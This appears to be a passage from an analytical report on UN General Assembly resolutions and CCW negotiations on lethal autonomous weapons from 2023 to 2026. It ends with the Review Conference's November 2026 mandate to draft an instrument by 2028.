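The consensus rule does not apply in the General Assembly, and in 2023 Austria took the subject there with 42 co-sponsors. Support for a treaty had been growing outside Geneva. That February, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved Austria's draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were among those that abstained. The UN's voting record lists 26 members as not voting in December, so the lower total in favour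 does not indicate that states had changed their positions.

The Assembly asked for much less than Guterres had, and did not call for a treaty or endorse his date. In resolution 78/241 it stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns about autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the GGE, and recognised his efforts in the *New Agenda for Peace*. It also requested a report from him on the views of governments and others, and put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

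A state could therefore vote in favour without supporting a treaty. The United States voted yes, but according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023), its delegate said that the time was "not right" to begin negotiating a binding instrument and that the country would not support a parallel process outside Geneva. It preferred draft articles that would clarify how existing law applies, which it had submitted to the GGE with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

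Russia voted no at the same meeting, partly because it saw the resolution as an attempt to undermine the GGE, where all the states doing serious work on these weapons take part. It also argued that existing law needs no updating and that autonomous weapons can be more efficient and less prone to error than human operators. It opposed any binding instrument or moratorium. Iran abstained partly because the draft did not define lethal autonomous weapons and partly because it thought human rights did not belong in a disarmament text.

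### The 2024 report and the second resolution

Guterres published the report on 6 August 2024. He found in the submissions "widespread concern" that the weapons could change warfare and erode existing law, and "widespread recognition" that human control is essential for accountability and compliance. Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* also quotes his finding of a "strong sense that time is running out". He again asked states to conclude a two-tier treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, welcomed his attention to concerns missing from the Geneva talks. It attributed their omission partly to the absence of many states from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

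The Assembly had asked him to reflect the full range of views and annex the submissions. The request for a treaty by 2026 was his own conclusion, and the word "widespread" does not show who disagreed. Russia answered him that November in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), rejecting "artificial deadlines" and any attempt to prejudge the outcome of the talks.

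The occasion was a second Austrian resolution, under which the UN would hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, open to every member state, including those outside the CCW. The First Committee approved it on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/62 on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the official vote record.

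Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) names Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the opponents. India had moved from opposition to abstention. It still regarded the CCW as the proper forum because its parties can balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns. In *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2024), the country's Permanent Mission to the UN objected that parallel talks duplicate effort and resources.

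Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine had voted yes in 2023 but now abstained. Ukraine was at war with Russia, and the other five are NATO members on the alliance's eastern side. The war may have made them reluctant to encourage limits on weapons that they might need and that Russia refused to limit, though the votes alone do not prove it.

### New York, May 2025

Guterres opened the consultations on 12 May 2025 with a video message. Guterres, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’* (2025), repeats the Lisbon phrase almost word for word but adds the qualifier "without human control". He repeated the 2026 deadline but did not mention regulating weapons outside the ban. Someone who heard only this message could have concluded that he still wanted a simple ban.

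For two days, governments, academics and campaigners discussed the risks of autonomous weapons, including those to human rights. In *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025), Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told UN News that a consensus was emerging on the two-tier approach, which she called a "huge improvement". Governments still disagreed about what makes a weapon autonomous and how to write "meaningful human control" into law. Van Rooijen said negotiations had not yet begun and called this a problem.

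In autumn 2025, Guterres was still asking for a treaty by 2026. Robotics & Automation News (2025) quotes him as saying that recent conflicts had become "testing grounds for AI-powered targeting and autonomy". On 6 November 2025, less than fourteen months before his deadline expired, the First Committee approved a third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) says it called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", so a large majority of governments had asked only for preparations.

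### Elements of an instrument

Those elements came from a mandate that the CCW parties had agreed on 17 November 2023, about two weeks after the first vote in New York. The mandate gave the GGE up to twenty days across 2024 and 2025 to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the work and briefed the New York consultations on it, as he recounts in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025).

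Under this mandate, delegates could, for example, draft a prohibition on unpredictable weapons without deciding whether it would go into a treaty or a non-binding declaration. This allowed opponents of a treaty to take part in the drafting. The group could also finish its task without any state agreeing to be bound, and the parties would still need another consensus decision to negotiate a protocol.

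The majority in New York could not add a protocol to the CCW, because it is a separate treaty and only its parties can do that. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so the 166 votes put political pressure on Russia, but it could still object in Geneva.

The Assembly could have started its own negotiations. It had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, by a vote in 2013. But governments opposed to a treaty on autonomous weapons could have stayed out of it, as major powers did with the landmine ban. The majority behind the 2023 resolution also might not have held in a vote to start negotiations. The United States had voted for the resolution while ruling out both a parallel process and immediate treaty negotiations, and other governments may have found it easy to vote yes because it required so little.

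## The deadline year and its outcome, 2026

When the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met in March 2026, fewer than ten months remained before Guterres's end-of-year deadline, and a treaty by then was already almost impossible. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the group had until September to agree on a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said progress was urgently needed. But even if the group agreed on a text, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would not decide until November whether to open negotiations. The landmine treaty, which its supporters wrote unusually fast and without the major powers, took fourteen months from Axworthy's invitation to the signing.

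### Killer robots and target lists

In July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Guterres called autonomous weapons his "main concern". They had taken up four sentences of his Lisbon speech. He also adopted the campaigners' name for them, saying, "Let us call them what they are: killer robots." According to Common Dreams, he again described machines that select a target and take a life as morally repugnant and politically unacceptable, and said international law must ban them.

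Guterres also used a new qualifier, "without human control and judgment". A sailor watching a ship's gun has control, because the sailor can stop it, but may have only seconds to judge anything. The gun could be banned if a lawful weapon needs both control and judgment, but it would be allowed if the ban covers only weapons that lack both. Guterres did not specify which reading he meant, and he had left his earlier wordings just as open.

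Guterres's view of regulation had changed more than his view of weapons. In Lisbon he had said that few areas needed international law, so his demand for a weapons treaty looked like an exception to his general advice. It no longer looked like one by July 2026, when he said that "innovation needs guardrails" and that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned people's trust because their makers were held to account.

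Guterres asked governments not to "wait for atrocity to act", and critics replied that the atrocities had already happened. Common Dreams quotes a social media user who accused Israel of using AI to commit genocide while Guterres was "still talking in IFs". The site describes an October 2023 strike on the Jabalia refugee camp in Gaza, in which Israel aimed several 2,000-pound bombs at one Hamas commander and killed at least 126 people, including 68 children. It also cites the war on Iran, where the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, reportedly helped US commanders select 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces hit a girls' school in Minab in that period. Iranian officials said 156 people died there, including at least 120 children.

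Maven and Habsora, the Israeli system, propose targets, and people decide whether to attack them, so neither is an autonomous weapon. The officers who ordered the Jabalia strike knew whom they wanted to kill and chose the place and the bombs. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the strike. Common Dreams itself puts much of the blame on human decisions, including a policy that let fairly junior officers order attacks on any fighter regardless of civilian casualties. It gives no evidence that Maven picked the school.

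The critics still have a point, because the distinction depends on the officer making a real decision. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. The US military wants to reach a thousand AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises an article in The Guardian. A hundred officers sharing that work would have six minutes for each target. Ten officers would have 36 seconds, and could do little more than approve whatever the software proposed. That would be legal under a treaty that required only human intervention, but might not be under one that required human judgment, the word Guterres had just added.

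### The second joint appeal

On 25 August Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), renewed their 2023 joint call. The ICRC (2026) summarised it as a request for states to "urgently adopt new international rules". The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the warning, "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

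In 2023 the two had called the autonomous targeting of humans a line "that we must not cross", so they now sounded more alarmed. Their 2026 statement is somewhat hard to reconcile with the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published the same month, which describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and spreading fast. Both can be true if the weapons now in use mostly attack missiles, radars and vehicles. For example, nobody had proved that the Kargu-2 in Libya chose a human target by itself.

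The ICRC had also relaxed its timetable. In 2023 it wanted states to finish a treaty by 2026. In its August paper, it called the Review Conference in November an opportunity "to launch negotiations for a new protocol". Negotiations that began in late November could not realistically produce a treaty by the end of December.

### An agreed definition

The GGE worked from what delegates called the rolling text, a draft that its chair revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was unfinished but a sufficient basis for negotiations. By 4 September 2026 more than 70 states had taken that position, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots.

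In den Bosch opened the last session by reminding delegates that their task was to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus, "nothing less, but also nothing more". He told them that their time had effectively run out (United Nations, 2026). The delegates adopted a final report by consensus on Friday 4 September. Dorian Burkhalter of the Swiss news site swissinfo reported that, after heated discussions, they had agreed on a definition of the weapons and some basic principles (*Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*).

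The definition was an advance after twelve years of talks without one, and it greatly weakened Finland's old objection that states should first agree on what they were banning. But the definition was part of a non-binding text, so accepting it committed no government to a treaty. Turkey, for instance, told the session that the elements were "a solid basis" for further work, according to a United Nations transcript. Two months later, Turkey was among the countries resisting a binding agreement.

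In October the General Assembly's First Committee voted on autonomous weapons for the fourth year running. It approved the resolution with 163 votes in favour, compared with 156 in 2025 and 164 in 2023. Support in the committee was still very broad, but it had not grown since the first vote.

### One year, two years or five

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. In a video message about six weeks before his deadline, Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and to prevent the use and spread of "these merciless weapons". He had returned to the two-tier approach after speaking only of a ban in July.

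The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had been more specific the Friday before. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that he wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "either by design or in practice", and any whose functions and effects users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control. Both tests are strict. A munition designed to destroy trucks also kills their drivers in practice. Engineers often cannot explain why machine-learning software classified an object as it did, even when the software is usually right. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would probably pass both tests, but few weapons that rely on machine learning would.

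A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. Peru proposed a two-year route to a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed taking five years. According to The Guardian, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also argued for a non-binding agreement instead of a binding law.

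Most states at the meeting wanted more than that. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. JURIST, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one, and a government that is open to a treaty may still object to its terms. The Guardian counted China, Iran and Ukraine among the countries that expressed support or willingness. Ukraine is the most surprising of these, since it was fighting a war with drones and had abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution.

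Russia argued, as it had for years, that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that it also raised procedural objections and cited a working paper it had submitted to the GGE in 2024, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Anonymous diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while American delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny found no Russian reply in the article. The diplomats' complaint fits Russia's record, since in 2018 it blocked negotiations and had the following year's talks shortened.

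The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a swissinfo report whose opening is reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russian delaying tactics may have used up the week, but the United States would still have objected if Russia had been more cooperative.

The Guardian reported that the United States, though still reluctant to accept a binding treaty, said Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week.

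Bonnie Docherty, senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, dismissed the American timetable and said governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. She had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, so she knew it could be done. But most of the governments that negotiated those treaties already wanted a ban, and they worked outside the CCW, so Russia and the United States had no veto. Those treaties are better evidence of how fast willing states can move than of what the CCW could do in 15 months.

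Others complained because the conference excluded several states outside the CCW from the negotiations. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair in protest. At least 65 of the UN's 193 members do not belong to the convention, but they had been able to take part in the 2025 consultations in New York.

### The mandate of 21 November

The conference ended just before five on Saturday morning, after all-night negotiations. It gave the GGE a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST, the group will then recommend whether that instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

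The 2023 mandate required the group to formulate only the "elements" of an instrument, but the group must now write the whole text. The two years match Peru's timetable and are much closer to what the seven states wanted than to the five years the United States wanted. But the parties did not accept Peru's goal of a binding protocol.

Deciding the legal form last will affect the drafting. A government that expects a declaration can accept strict rules, because breaking them would have no legal consequences. If the text then looks likely to become a protocol, that government has a reason to reopen every sentence. Supporters of a treaty, by contrast, are tempted to weaken the rules until Russia and the United States might accept them as binding. If states had tried to settle the form first, they would not have agreed on a mandate.

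The consensus rule lets one state hold up the text in the GGE, the group's recommendation on its form, or the parties' adoption of a protocol. The CCW's record is not encouraging. Its parties have not agreed on new limits on using any weapon since they amended the landmine rules in May 1996. The Guardian reported that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, but that overlooks the 2003 protocol on explosives left behind after a war.

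The Swiss foreign ministry said the planned instrument would regulate the "use" of the weapons. If the drafters take that word literally, states could keep developing, stockpiling and selling them, which is close to what China wanted in 2018.

Even a successful negotiation would take time to have legal effect. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only states that have consented. The ban on blinding lasers, which hardly anyone opposed, was adopted in October 1995 and entered into force in July 1998. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would enter into force in 2031.

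### A step forward or a lowest common denominator

The Swiss government called the mandate a significant step forward. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as saying that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions. Switzerland had reason to present the result favourably, since Thöni had run the conference and had spent the week working on the compromise with Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer Salcedo. But the ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument, that the consensus rule had made this impossible, and that the main work was still to come.

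The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator, and said it would delay a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said governments had decided it was "sufficient to just talk about this for the 14th year".

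Tegmark's description is a little unfair, because the GGE now has an instrument to write and a deadline for finishing it, neither of which it had in 2018. The ICRC's complaint is harder to dispute. Guterres, the ICRC and most of the governments present had asked the conference to at least order negotiations on a treaty, and it did not.

Guterres's deadline and his second term both run out on 31 December 2026. The experts will start drafting after he has left office.
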